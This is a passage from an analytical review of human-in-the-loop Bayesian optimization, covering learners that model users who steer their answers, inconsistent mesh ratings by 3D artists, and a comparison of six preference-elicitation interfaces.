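Peltola and colleagues had already built and tested a learner that accounts for steering in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. Their learner has a fixed set of options, asks about one at a time, and gets a yes or a no. In their main task, the options are words, and the learner tries to find a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it.

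The model has three layers. The innermost is an ordinary learner that takes each answer at face value. Around it is a teacher who knows the target and chooses answers to steer that ordinary learner. The outermost layer is the learner that actually asks the questions, and it interprets each answer as a move by such a teacher. For a teacher who plans one question ahead, the probability of a yes is

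P(yes) = exp(βV_yes) / (exp(βV_yes) + exp(βV_no))

where V_yes is the expected relevance of the next word if the teacher says yes, V_no is the same for a no, and β plays the part of τ. The relevance of the current word drops out, because the learner has already asked about it.

Answers from such a teacher can carry more information than honest ones. Suppose there are two unrelated options and the first is better. A teacher who always plans perfectly says yes to the first and no to the second. A learner that accounts for this can identify the better option from one answer about either, whereas an ordinary learner has to ask about both several times.

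Peltola and colleagues simulated every pairing of teacher and learner. Each of 100 runs used 100 words, drawn at random from a set of 10,000, and lasted 30 questions. The score was the total relevance of the words the learner asked about.

| | Learner takes answers at face value | Learner expects steering |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful teacher | Baseline | Markedly worse |
| Steering teacher | Markedly better | Better still |

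Honest answers carried little information in this task. Under the formula that set the relevance scores, a truthful teacher says yes to an unrelated word about 2% of the time, so a learner almost always receives a "no" until it gets close. In a variant where that rate is about 12%, steering an ordinary learner helped less. In the steering study, too, the benefit of a lie depended on how badly the search did without it.

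In the most successful pairing, the teacher plans its answers for an ordinary learner, but the actual learner interprets them differently. This mismatch does no harm because the learner's model of the teacher is exactly right, including the value of β. A real person would not match the learner's model so closely.

Peltola and colleagues built a third learner to guard against a mismatch. It treats each answer as truthful with probability 1 − α and as steering with probability α. It starts without favoring any value of α and estimates α from the answers. In the simulations, it did about as well with each kind of teacher as a learner that was given the teacher's type in advance.

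They then tested this mixed learner with people. Ten university students and researchers answered up to 15 questions per round, of the form "Is this word relevant?", to help the system find a target as fast as possible. Each person did 20 rounds with the mixed learner and 20 with an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. Both sets of rounds used the same 20 targets and the same opening questions. The mixed learner collected more relevance on average, and the difference was significant at the 1% level after 12 questions.

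This is the only one of these experiments in which real people answered a learner that accounted for steering, and its within-person design makes the improvement fairly convincing despite the small sample. It is weaker evidence that the participants steered, because a person could follow a sensible convention of saying yes to any word closer to the target than the previous one, without predicting what the system would do. Such answers might also suit the mixed learner better, since a yes would then mean that it should search nearby. The ten participants also knew the answer that the system was looking for, as did those in the steering study.

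### Beliefs that lag behind the evidence

A person's picture of a model can also go wrong gradually, if they adjust it too little after each new fact. Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, include this in their user model. Their person has a Gaussian process of their own about f and revises it by

new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × correctly updated belief

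With α = 0 the person learns from each observation as well as possible, with α = 0.6 their belief moves 40% of the way to that ideal update, and with α = 1 they ignore the observation. (This α is unrelated to the one in the mixed learner.) The person then uses a UCB rule, with some random error, to act on the resulting belief.

In this work an assistant picks one coordinate of each query, the person picks the other, and both see the function's value there, rather than the person supplying it. The assistant estimates how conservative and how exploratory the person is from their choices, and uses that estimate to plan ahead. Over 20 rounds with four types of simulated user, the planning assistant scored 6 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than one that ignored the user, though the standard deviations between runs were above 20. The averages do not clearly support Khoshvishkaie and colleagues'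 claim that the advantage was largest for conservative users. The largest gap, 9.8 points, came with α = 0.1, which by their formula means the user learns almost perfectly.

The same updating rule could describe a person's belief about the optimizer, although nobody has tested this. Someone who underestimates how far each report moves the model would tend to exaggerate more than necessary, like the person who answered 2 in the table above. Khoshvishkaie and colleagues simulated only users who followed the rule that the assistant assumed, so their results don't show how an assistant performs with people who follow a different one.

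### Correcting someone who told the truth

An optimizer that accounts for steering will sometimes get its values from a person who doesn't steer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares this mismatch with its reverse, for robots that learn a goal from human behavior. A literal person just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach it to a robot that interprets behavior literally. Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal person as pedagogic gives worse results than treating a pedagogic person as literal.

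The ordering follows in two steps. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with one that looks for teaching cannot help. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so the two do at least as well as a literal person and a literal robot. The second step requires the person to understand the robot. Katt and Kaski's misinformed person does not understand the optimizer, and does worse by steering than by reporting honestly when the optimizer takes reports at face value. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a literal reading is safe with people who steer badly.

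A small example shows how the correction goes wrong. A taster likes recipe A on 40% of tastings and recipe B on 20%. The optimizer is given these two percentages but not which recipe each belongs to, and starts with even odds. It displays the question "Did you like it?"

If the optimizer takes answers at face value, a yes to A doubles the odds that A is the better recipe (0.4 against 0.2), and a no multiplies them by 0.75 (0.6 against 0.8). Suppose instead that the optimizer models the taster as steering by the rule of Peltola and colleagues, with their β of 20. It assumes the taster expects a yes to A to raise the chance of getting A next from 30% to 70%. Then V_yes and V_no differ by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and βV differs by 1.6. A taster who prefers A would say yes to A 83% of the time, and one who prefers B would say yes 17% of the time. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds for A by about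 5, and each no divides them by about 5.

The taster is in fact truthful, tries A ten times, and likes it four times, exactly as the 40% would predict.

| What the optimizer assumes | Probability that A is better, after ten honest answers |
|---|---|
| The taster is truthful | 74% |
| The taster is steering | 4% |
| Either, with even odds at the start | 64% |

The optimizer that assumes steering becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. It treats each honest "no" as a request for the other recipe, and an honest taster says no to A more often than yes, even though A is better. More tastings of A would make the error worse. If the optimizer then switches to B, the taster mostly says no to B too, and after two such answers the odds are even again. The optimizer could keep switching between the recipes like this for a long time.

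The reverse mistake, treating a steering taster as honest, does little harm here. A taster who prefers A and steers would say yes to about eight of ten tastings, and an optimizer that takes those answers at face value would put the probability of A at 99%. The last row of the table shows a simplified version of the mixed learner, which assumes that the taster either steers throughout or never does. It is somewhat less confident than the optimizer that assumed honesty, but it also infers, with 85% probability, that this taster was honest. The mixture covers only these two kinds of people, so its protection does not extend to someone who steers on a wrong belief or is merely tired.

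### How many layers to model

If the optimizer starts to correct for steering, a perceptive person might notice and steer differently, and the optimizer would then need another correction. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, sort user models by how much of this mutual adaptation they include. The simplest models specify the user's behavior in advance. Others learn a profile of the user's tastes, or assume the user plans but regards the system as unchanging. The most elaborate models assume the user knows that the system adapts to their answers.

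Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, describe further levels of this regress. A system that models people as steering it can pick questions that reveal its current beliefs, so that people steer with a more accurate idea of them. A person who realizes this can ask what a question was meant to convey. At a higher level still, a system might ask a question with an obvious answer to show that the question is rhetorical. They expect approximations to become necessary at some level, but do not say which.

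They also simulated how a person could infer a system's belief without any display. A car website offers pairs of prices and asks which suits the customer better. The simulated customer works out which belief would make those questions most informative and attributes it to the system. Five questions were enough when the system's uncertainty centered on one price range. When the system was unsure between a cheap and an expensive group, the customer saw 20 questions and recovered roughly where the two groups were, though not always the exact belief. However, the simulated customer knew how the system chose its questions, which real customers would also have to guess.

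Each layer adds computation, because the optimizer has to simulate a person who is simulating an optimizer. In the bandit of Peltola and colleagues, each answer has Kᵀ possible futures, where K is the number of options and T is how many steps the teacher plans ahead. With 100 words as options and four steps, that is 100 million futures. They replaced the possible next words with a single weighted average, which cuts the number to eight. The planning assistant of Khoshvishkaie and colleagues took about a minute per move, too slow to use with people. Human limits may make the deeper layers unnecessary. Peltola and colleagues mostly used one-step planning because they did not expect people to predict a system's behavior far ahead, though simulated teachers who planned three or four steps did better.

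An optimizer could correct the person's beliefs instead of their reports. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learning agent that models what its human teacher believes about it. When the agent detects that a bias has probably misled the teacher about what it has learned, it gives corrective feedback. In an in-person study, people taught this agent more informatively than they taught agents without such a model, and found its feedback more helpful. The study covered only two biases in a simple task, and the amount of computation the method needs is still an obstacle to using it in larger tasks. But if the agent's model of the person is wrong, giving feedback does less damage than altering the reports, because a truthful taster loses only a few seconds to an unnecessary explanation of the optimizer's estimates and the optimizer still has the honest score.

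## 3D artists whose ratings did not lead to a satisfactory model

The participants in the steering study gave false reports on purpose, and they could see where the maximum was. Someone who rates designs at work usually doesn't know which design is best or how the optimizer will react, and just wants it to produce something usable. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) found that these ratings can still contradict one another. Two professional 3D artists used their system for three months, and only 12% of the searches that reached optimization ended with a satisfactory model. Ou and colleagues think the failures probably began with errors in human judgment. But the searches were also short, and many might have failed even with perfect ratings.

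### From ratings to comparisons

The surface of a 3D model is a mesh of small polygons, mostly triangles and quadrilaterals. A mesh with more polygons can show more detail but takes more computing to display. Some models in this project had millions of polygons, and simplifying them usually took experts days or weeks. Software can remove polygons automatically, but someone has to choose its settings. The program built by Ou and colleagues had nine. x is one combination of the nine settings, and f(x) is how good the artist finds the resulting mesh. The artist has to weigh the number of polygons removed against the model's appearance and the arrangement of its polygon edges.

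In each round the system produced four variants of a model. The artist rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave a 0 to skip a variant with faulty geometry. The software converted the ratings into pairwise preferences. Ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 1, for example, give six comparisons: the third variant beats the other three, the second beats the first and the fourth, and the first beats the fourth. The optimizer used these comparisons to choose four new combinations of settings.

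The conversion keeps only the order of the ratings. Ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 1 give the same six comparisons as 3, 4, 5 and 1. This helps when an artist becomes stricter with all four variants at once, because the comparisons do not change, but it also means that four poor meshes can produce the same data as four good ones. No comparison directly links a variant from the second round with one from the sixth, so the model can relate them only through the kernel.

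### Results in the field and in the lab

The artists used the system almost daily and could also inspect the models in other software. They started 549 searches, of which 415 ended in the first round without any optimization. The other 134 continued until the artist was satisfied or reset the search. Ou and colleagues then ran a lab study where 20 people each did ten searches. The searches used five simpler models, such as a teapot and a cow, each shown once with its polygon edges visible and once without.

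| | Field study | Lab study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 professional artists | 20, of whom 4 had over a year of industry experience |
| Searches with optimization | 134 | 200 |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Longest search | 23 rounds | 11 rounds (the limit) |
| Satisfactory result | 16 (12%) | 97 (48.5%) |

The 415 searches that ended early are hard to classify. Some may have ended for technical reasons, since the data published by Ou and colleagues include separate lists of sessions with broken models, without an initial simplification and without optimization. In others, the artist may have been happy with one of the first four variants. The success rate across all 549 searches would be 3% if none of the 415 ended this way and 79% if all of them did. The 12% success rate applies only to searches that went beyond the first variants, and these probably involved the harder models.

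The difference between 12% and 48.5% does not show that the artists rated less consistently than the lab participants, because the artists' models were more complex and professionals may expect more. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, later tested 60 people on summarizing text, enhancing photos and simplifying 3D models. The more experienced participants were less satisfied with their results, although these were about as good as the novices' on nearly every objective measure. However, the study did not compare professionals with amateurs, and none of the 20 participants in the 3D task called themselves an expert.

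### Whether the ratings improved during a search

Ou and colleagues expected the average rating in a successful search to rise from round to round and the spread of the ratings to shrink. They checked this in the 79 lab searches that lasted at least four rounds. Using an augmented Dickey-Fuller test, they classified 36 as stationary, meaning that the ratings fluctuated around a constant level. They applied a Mann-Kendall test to the other 43 and found a significant rise in the average rating in only four, and a significant fall in the spread in only one.

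These tests give weak evidence that ratings failed to improve. The null hypothesis of the Dickey-Fuller test is that a series is non-stationary, as Crash Statistics' *Stationarity tests* explains. The 43 searches are those with too little evidence of a constant level to reject that hypothesis. Each search had between 4 and 11 rounds, so the test was unlikely to reject it.

The Mann-Kendall test has a similar problem. It counts the pairs of rounds in which the later round has the higher average. Four averages in random order have a 1/24 chance of rising every time, so even an unbroken rise over four rounds has a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Ou and colleagues report the four rising searches at p < 0.001, which an exact test can reach only with seven or more rounds. So four of the 43 searches showed a clear rise, and many of the other 39 may have been too short to show one.

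The tests also left out the 121 lab searches that ended before the fourth round. People could stop when they were satisfied, so these searches probably included many of the successes.

Even in a longer search, the average rating can stay flat while the models improve. One of the two professionals, artist A, said that he tended to give one model a terrible rating in every round. Someone who spreads the ratings over the whole scale each time will have the same average in every round, however good the variants become. The average also includes variants that the optimizer chose for exploration, some of which should turn out badly. The best mesh found so far would be a fairer measure of progress, but to identify it, the artists would have to compare meshes across rounds, which was not part of the system.

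Ou and colleagues also tested whether the optimizer's estimate of the best share of polygons to remove changed during a search. It rose significantly in three searches and fell in six. They take this as further evidence that the loop did not improve its results, but the optimizer was meant to satisfy the rater, and a rater who cares about appearance may want to keep more polygons. In the field, meshes with more polygons removed received slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.07), while in the lab there was no relation. Neither figure measures how many mistakes people made, because the task was to balance polygon removal against quality. In their conference slides, Ou and colleagues answer "Partially" to the question of whether the optimization worked.

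The evidence that the artists were dissatisfied is stronger than the evidence that their ratings did not rise, because it comes directly from how the searches ended. Ou and colleagues went through individual cases with the two artists to find out why they were dissatisfied.

### A head, a cylinder and a wheel

The clearest error involved four variants of a head, which artist A rated 5, 3, 4 and 1 although the last two were the same mesh. The optimizer therefore treated the second head as worse than the third and better than the fourth. At least two of the six pairwise comparisons from that round had to be wrong.

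Artist A said that his ratings depended strongly on what he had seen before. Ou and colleagues cite this as an example of anchoring, in which earlier information influences a later judgment. Earlier rounds may well have made him more or less strict overall, but they do not easily explain why he rated two identical heads three points apart, because both heads were in the same round. His habit of giving one terrible rating per round explains the difference better. Once he had decided that one of the four meshes had to get a 1, he could easily give an identical mesh a 4.

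The cylinder is a less convincing example of an error. Artist B gave a 4 to one variant and a 3 to an almost identical one with fewer polygons and better symmetry. He explained that the first variant handled the difficult inner edges better. Ou and colleagues say that both had similar defects there, and suggest that he judged the mesh by its resemblance to other cases. He may also have noticed a small difference and cared more about it than about the number of polygons. Ou and colleagues asked artists for ratings because mesh quality involves subjective judgments, so an objective measure cannot show that this rating was wrong. A one-point difference between two near-identical meshes could also be noise.

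Artist B rated all four variants of the wheel 5 because he missed faulty geometry at the back of one, which should have received a 0. The software showed the wheel from the front, and he decided quickly, based on the tire and his experience with similar models. Ou and colleagues connect this case with several biases, including reliance on easily remembered examples and reduced sensitivity after many good results, but the camera angle is enough to explain the mistake. Because the four ratings were equal, they contained no information for the optimizer that one combination of settings had damaged the model.

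Ou and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings looked inconsistent, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often. Someone could measure the frequency in the lab data by finding every round that contained two identical meshes and counting how often their ratings differed, without deciding which mesh was objectively better.

### Earlier results and changing goals

Artist B also said that after a partly good result, "it gets frustrating to see the more flawed output". Ou and colleagues link this to loss aversion, the tendency to keep what one has rather than take a risk for something better. They suggest that people become more critical after seeing several good results and then reject new variants that are objectively good.

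On their slides, Ou and colleagues illustrate loss aversion with a user who has seen better results before and complains that they are now "getting worse and worse". Someone whose results really were getting worse could equally make this complaint. If the user is right, the low ratings are accurate and the optimizer needs them. To show loss aversion, one would have to find that the same mesh gets a lower rating after a good result than it would have otherwise.

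Anchoring and loss aversion can also bias ratings in opposite directions. Anchoring usually pulls a judgment towards the earlier value, so a user would rate a mediocre mesh higher after an excellent one, whereas loss aversion would make the user more critical and lower the rating. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the same mesh to some people after good variants and to others after poor ones. The interviews show that earlier results influenced the artists, but not in which direction or by how much.

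The evidence for changing goals is more direct, because people can report a decision they made more reliably than an unconscious bias. Artist A said he sometimes stopped giving higher scores because "I had decided on a different objective", such as better visual quality with less reduction. Unverifiable World's *The Human at the Console*, a book chapter, describes how seeing a concrete result can change what people want. It cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often construct their preferences when asked about them.

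A rater whose goal changes can reverse a comparison without making a mistake. Suppose an artist scores a mesh by a weighted average of the percentage of polygons removed and its visual quality out of 100. Polygon removal counts for 60% of the score at first, but only 40% later in the search.

| Mesh | Polygons removed | Visual quality | Score at first | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60 | 78 | 72 |
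| B | 70% | 80 | 74 | 76 |

The artist honestly prefers A early in the search and B later. An optimizer that assumes one fixed function has to treat one of these answers as noise, which leaves it uncertain which is better. Two contradictory answers cannot show whether the reversal is noise or a change of goal. If it is noise, the optimizer should combine the old and new answers. If the goal has changed, the old answers describe a function that the artist no longer wants to maximize, and the optimizer should give them less weight.

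### Too few ratings for nine parameters

The average field search had about four rounds, or 16 ratings, to choose nine settings. More than half were probably shorter, because a few very long searches raised the average. Ou and colleagues do not discuss whether this was enough.

A satisfactory mesh is much harder to find by chance when there are more parameters. Suppose a mesh is satisfactory whenever every parameter lies in the correct half of its range. One combination in 32 is then satisfactory with five parameters, but only one in 512 with nine. The table gives the chance that at least one variant shown to the rater is satisfactory if the software picks all the settings at random and the rater makes no mistakes.

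| Rounds of four variants | Nine parameters | Five parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 40% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 20 | 14% | 92% |

The share of satisfactory settings is unknown, and it surely differed between models. Ou and colleagues had also tuned the starting settings in pilot tests, which may have put the first variants closer to a good result. An optimizer should do better than random choice, but only after it has some ratings to learn from. *The Intelligence in the Loop* (Ou, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, describes a procedure for such experiments in which the first four rounds only collect ratings of settings spread over the whole range. The optimizer first chooses a setting in the fifth round, and the average field search had ended by then.

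Ou and colleagues' reason for thinking that the failures began with human error is that every search started from the same prior. Differences in the prior therefore can't explain why some searches succeeded and others failed, but the prior may still have been poor for all of them. They used a Matérn kernel with a fixed length scale of 2 for every parameter. If the parameters ran from 0 to 1, as they did in the 2023 study, moving one parameter across its full range would leave a correlation of 0.83. This would imply that any single parameter has only a modest effect and that all nine matter equally. But a setting that controls how many polygons to remove would probably matter much more than the others. The choice of acquisition function may also have contributed, since Kim (2025), in *Exploration of Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, found that how well these functions perform depends on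 the number of dimensions.

The 2023 study by Ou, Mayer and Butz removed some of these disadvantages. Its 3D task had five parameters, searches could last 20 rounds, and the optimizer allowed for noisy comparisons. Across the three tasks, ratings rose by 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. This was statistically significant, but it adds up to only 0.04 over 20 rounds, about a sixth of the step between neighboring labels such as "fair" and "good". A shortage of rounds therefore probably doesn't fully explain the flat ratings, although average ratings have the same weaknesses as a measure of progress that they had in the earlier study. The two studies also differed in optimizer, interface and participants as well as in the number of parameters, so comparing them cannot show what each change contributed.

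Inconsistent ratings and short searches also worsen each other's effects. Ou, Mayer and Butz acknowledge that an optimizer needs many more rounds when its input is noisy. Suppose a rater puts two similar meshes in the right order 75% of the time, with independent errors. The rater would have to compare them nine times for a 95% chance that most of the answers are right. An average field search had room for only 16 ratings, so even moderate noise could have ruined a search that was barely long enough for a consistent rater.

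A simulated rater could help separate the two causes. Ou and colleagues measured how closely a simplified model resembled the original from five camera positions. A program could combine that measure with the share of polygons removed to rate every variant consistently. If the optimizer still failed after four rounds, human error would not be needed to explain the failures. Adding errors to the simulated ratings, such as one terrible rating per round, would show how much they harm the results. A second test would have people rate randomly chosen variants instead of the optimizer's, to see whether the optimizer helped at all.

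Ou and colleagues did not use simulated users, which they suggest as future work. They say they avoided comparing different versions of the system in the field because they had only two users and did not want to confuse them. They also say their evaluation examines "only statistical correlation", not causes.

### The proposed remedies

Ou and colleagues propose several changes to the interface but did not test them. One is a timeline of saved results that the artist can return to. Whatever caused the failures, an artist could use it to keep the best mesh from an earlier round when later ones were worse. It could also reduce the frustration that artist B described. It is less clear whether the timeline would make ratings more accurate, because a good result that stays on the screen might make people stricter with new ones. If the artist rated a saved mesh again next to the new variants, the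 optimizer would also get the comparisons across rounds that it lacked. The optimizer in Ou's later experiments similarly includes the current best option among those it shows.

Another proposal is to tell the artist whether the system is exploring or is refining a good result. An artist who knew that a bad variant was an experiment might be less likely to conclude that the search was failing. Ou and colleagues expect this to stop people from judging by earlier examples, but the interviews provide no evidence for that. The message would also be a simplification, since an acquisition function such as UCB combines exploration and exploitation in every query. The steering study also suggests that people who see more of what the optimizer is doing may adjust their ratings to influence it.

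Highlighting the differences between meshes or showing the models from behind would address the mistake with the wheel more directly. The interface in the 2023 study let people rotate all four models together. Software could also check for some kinds of faulty geometry before asking anyone for a rating, which would prevent errors and reduce the number of ratings needed.

Ou and colleagues also suggest occasionally showing an earlier result again to check for consistency. This would measure rating errors, which the study did not do, but they point out that it needs more rounds and assumes stable preferences. If a mesh gets a 4 in the second round and a 2 in the sixth, the cause could be noise, a stricter standard or a new goal. Experimenters can track a gradual change in standards by repeatedly showing a control item. Two copies of a mesh in the same round, like the identical heads, would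 measure noise with little influence from changes over time, so using both kinds of repeat would help to distinguish noise from change. But repeating one mesh per round would use a quarter of the ratings, leaving 12 in a four-round search for choosing nine settings.

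## A comparison of six ways to ask for a judgment

Many systems ask people for choices or rankings instead of numbers, partly because choices and rankings stay the same when a person becomes stricter about every option. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou and colleagues, written in 2022 and posted in October 2026) compares six ways of asking in an experiment with 360 people. Rating one option at a time did poorly. The evidence for the interface the paper recommends is much weaker than the evidence for this result, partly because the paper's text and tables disagree.

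### What a comparison keeps and what it loses

Suppose a taster values cookie A at 5 and cookie B at 6. On Monday the taster gives A a 5. By Friday the taster has become two points stricter about everything, and gives B a 4. An optimizer that uses these ratings without correction ranks A above B. If the taster instead compares both cookies on Friday, the taster would rate them 3 and 4, and so picks B. The two-point shift cancels because it affects both cookies equally.

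The taster values another cookie, C, at 9. The taster prefers B to A and C to A, but these two answers don't show that C is four points better than A while B is only one point better. The optimizer can learn about distance only indirectly, for example from how often the taster's choice varies when a comparison is repeated. Under the logistic rule described below, the taster would choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A 98% of the time. A perfectly consistent taster would choose B over A every time, so repeating the question would reveal nothing more about the distance.

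Researchers also often claim that people are better at judging differences than absolute amounts. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) and *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) both cite Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory for this. That theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. It does not show whether someone's comparisons are more reliable than their ratings, which is one reason an experiment such as Ou and colleagues' is useful.

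### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Preferential Bayesian optimization searches for the best design using a person's comparisons or rankings. It assumes that these answers depend on an unobserved value function f, called the latent utility. As in the numerical version, f has a Gaussian-process prior.

The observation model has to turn utilities into choices. One approach assumes that a design's value to the person at any moment is f(x) plus a normal error with standard deviation σ, and that the person picks whichever design has the higher value at that moment. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the probability of preferring x₁ to x₂ is

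P(x₁ ≻ x₂) = Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / (√2σ))

This is the probit rule, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses. González and colleagues use the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, which has a similar curve:

P(x₁ ≻ x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(x₁) − f(x₂))))

Both rules depend only on the difference between two utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. In the probit rule, doubling both f and σ also leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore do not determine the zero point or the unit of f.

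After a set of answers D, the posterior is

p(f | D) ∝ p(f) ∏ᵢ P(winnerᵢ ≻ loserᵢ | f)

As with the model of a person who steers, the exact formulas for the posterior mean and variance no longer apply. A common substitute is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution that matches the posterior's peak and its curvature there. The curvature depends on how close the compared utilities are, so the answers now affect the model's uncertainty as well as its estimates.

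Brochu and colleagues had used such a model before the method had its present name. In their test, five people looked for a target among 38 images of materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. One image was always the current best estimate, and the software chose the other. People found the target after an average of 8.6 clicks when the software used expected improvement, 17.9 when it chose the most uncertain image, and 18.4 when it chose at random.

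González and colleagues gave the method its name and modeled the outcome of every possible pair directly. They point out that a pair with an unpredictable outcome is not always worth asking about, because the answer for two equally good designs stays random however often the person compares them. Their exploration rule therefore selects pairs for which the model's estimate of the outcome probability is uncertain. Another rule draws a random function from the posterior, takes the best design under that function, and pairs it with the opponent for which the model's estimate is most uncertain.

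### Getting more from each question

A single choice carries at most one bit of information, which is very little when a design has many settings. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, let the person move along a line through the space of designs and stop at the best point. With a starting design x and a direction ξ, the answer is

α* = argmax f(x + αξ)

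Choosing a point on the line amounts to judging it better than every other point on that line. In simulations with 2 to 20 dimensions, every version of this method did better than pairwise comparisons for the same number of queries. Counting queries favors the new method, though, because someone who moves a slider may inspect dozens of designs while answering one query.

Mikkola and colleagues also asked people to position a camphor molecule on a copper surface by adjusting one of six coordinates at a time. After 24 queries, a simulation moved the preferred arrangement to the nearest stable one. Lower energies are better, and two experts reached between −1.01 and −1.03 electronvolts, while a non-expert reached about −0.77. Both experts already knew the best solution, as did the participants in the steering study, so the test shows only that the queries can transfer a person's knowledge to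 the model.

Producing an option sometimes takes more time or money than judging it. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) reuses the previous option in each comparison, so each comparison requires only one new option.

### The six interfaces

Ou and colleagues gave half of their participants news articles to summarize and the other half photos to enhance. The optimizer adjusted four settings of a language model for the summaries, such as the length limit, and five color settings for the photos. Each person worked through three articles or three photos with one of six interfaces, all of which included an "I don't know" option.

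| Interface | What the person does in each round | Ties | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Sets a slider for one option | No | Numerical |
| Pair | Chooses between two options | Yes | Pairwise |
| Four ratings | Sets a slider for each of four options | Yes | Numerical |
| Strict ranking | Puts four options in order | No | Listwise |
| Ranking with ties | Puts four options in order | Yes | Listwise |
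| Labeled ranking | Places four options on a scale from terrible to excellent | Yes | Listwise |

The numerical optimizer fitted a Gaussian process to the ratings and used a form of expected improvement that allows for noise. The pairwise optimizer chose the pair whose better option had the highest expected utility. Ou and colleagues extended the pairwise method to rankings by estimating utilities from the rank order, fitting a second Gaussian process to those estimates, and using it to choose the next four options.

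As in Ou's dissertation, the optimizer began choosing settings in the fifth round, after a quasi-random sample. From then on, people could stop when they were satisfied, with a limit of 20 rounds.

Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360, with 30 for each combination of interface and task. They excluded people who, for example, gave inconsistent demographic answers or spent less than three seconds on a round of text or one second on a round of photos. The time limits were the same whether a round showed one option or four, so a person who rushed could pass more easily with four. Ou and colleagues do not say how many people they excluded from each interface, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining groups were still comparable.

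### Time, rounds and ties

In both tasks, people who gave a single rating per round needed more rounds than people who chose between a pair or gave four ratings. They also took longer per option. With photos, rating one picture took longer than choosing between two.

Ou and colleagues call the pair and the labeled ranking the winners. For these two methods, the study's regression coefficients convert to the following approximate figures for a typical participant.

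| | Text, pair | Text, labeled ranking | Photos, pair | Photos, labeled ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Rounds per search | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Tied pairs per search | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| "I don't know" answers per search | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction (0 to 100) | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |

The pair was much faster per round than the labeled ranking, and neither interface clearly needed fewer rounds. With photos, the pair also took less time per option, about 3.4 seconds compared with about 5.5, a significant difference in Ou and colleagues' table. They write that the pair did not save time per option, which is true for text but not for photos.

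They count the larger number of ties as an advantage of the labeled ranking, but four options form six pairs, so a search with that interface involved far more pairs that could tie. People expressed ties more readily with the labeled ranking only in the photo task, where they tied about 17% of all pairs with it and about 6% with the pair interface. In the text task, the shares were about 17% and 25%. The optimizers for the pair and the three rankings discarded ties, so the ties could not improve the search.

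The strict ranking shows why an interface should allow ties. In the text task, people who had to put all four summaries in order ticked "I don't know" about 1.1 times per search, compared with about 0.2 times when ties were allowed. Some probably ticked it to say that two summaries were equally good.

The optimizer also had little chance to help, because it chose the options in only about three of roughly seven rounds. Much of what people experienced was therefore the same quasi-random sample, whichever optimizer they had.

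### Satisfaction and utility

Ou and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with lists than with the pair. For the text task, they report average satisfaction scores of 64 for the pair and 74 for the ranking with ties. The coefficients in their table give averages of 69 and 59 instead, which reverses the order. For photos, the table gives 58 for the pair and 64 for the ranking with ties, which agrees with their conclusion. Neither source shows a significant difference in satisfaction between the pair and the labeled ranking in either task.

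The main evidence for the labeled ranking is that it produced higher utility. Ou and colleagues measured utility by people's own ratings where the interface collected them, and by the optimizer's estimate of latent utility for the pair and the rankings. They write that the labeled ranking did significantly better than all five other interfaces in both tasks. Their table of regression results supports this only for photos. It contains these differences from the labeled ranking, where a negative number means that the other interface did worse:

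| Interface | Measure | Text | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Ratings | −0.078 (p = 0.012) | −0.123 (p < 0.001) |
| Four ratings | Ratings | −0.042 (p = 0.169) | −0.183 (p < 0.001) |
| Pair | Estimated utility | +0.229 (p < 0.001) | −0.170 (p < 0.001) |
| Strict ranking | Estimated utility | −0.007 (p = 0.780) | −0.061 (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties | Estimated utility | −0.024 (p = 0.390) | −0.062 (p = 0.028) |

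In the text task, the labeled ranking did better than the single rating, did not differ significantly from three other interfaces, and did worse than the pair. A missing minus sign could explain the result for the pair but not the results for the other three. Reversing every sign would not help, because the labeled ranking would then do worse than every other interface in the photo task. The table may contain errors. In another of the study's tables, several baseline coefficients for photos match those for text to the third decimal, which looks like a copying mistake. Ou and colleagues have published their data and scripts, so someone could rerun the analysis to settle the matter.

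If the table is right, it supports the advice to avoid single ratings and to use the pair when speed matters. It also supports the labeled ranking for photos, though the advantage over the other two rankings is small, and two p-values near 0.03 are weak evidence among so many tests. It does not support the labeled ranking as the best choice for text.

### Separating the interface from the optimizer

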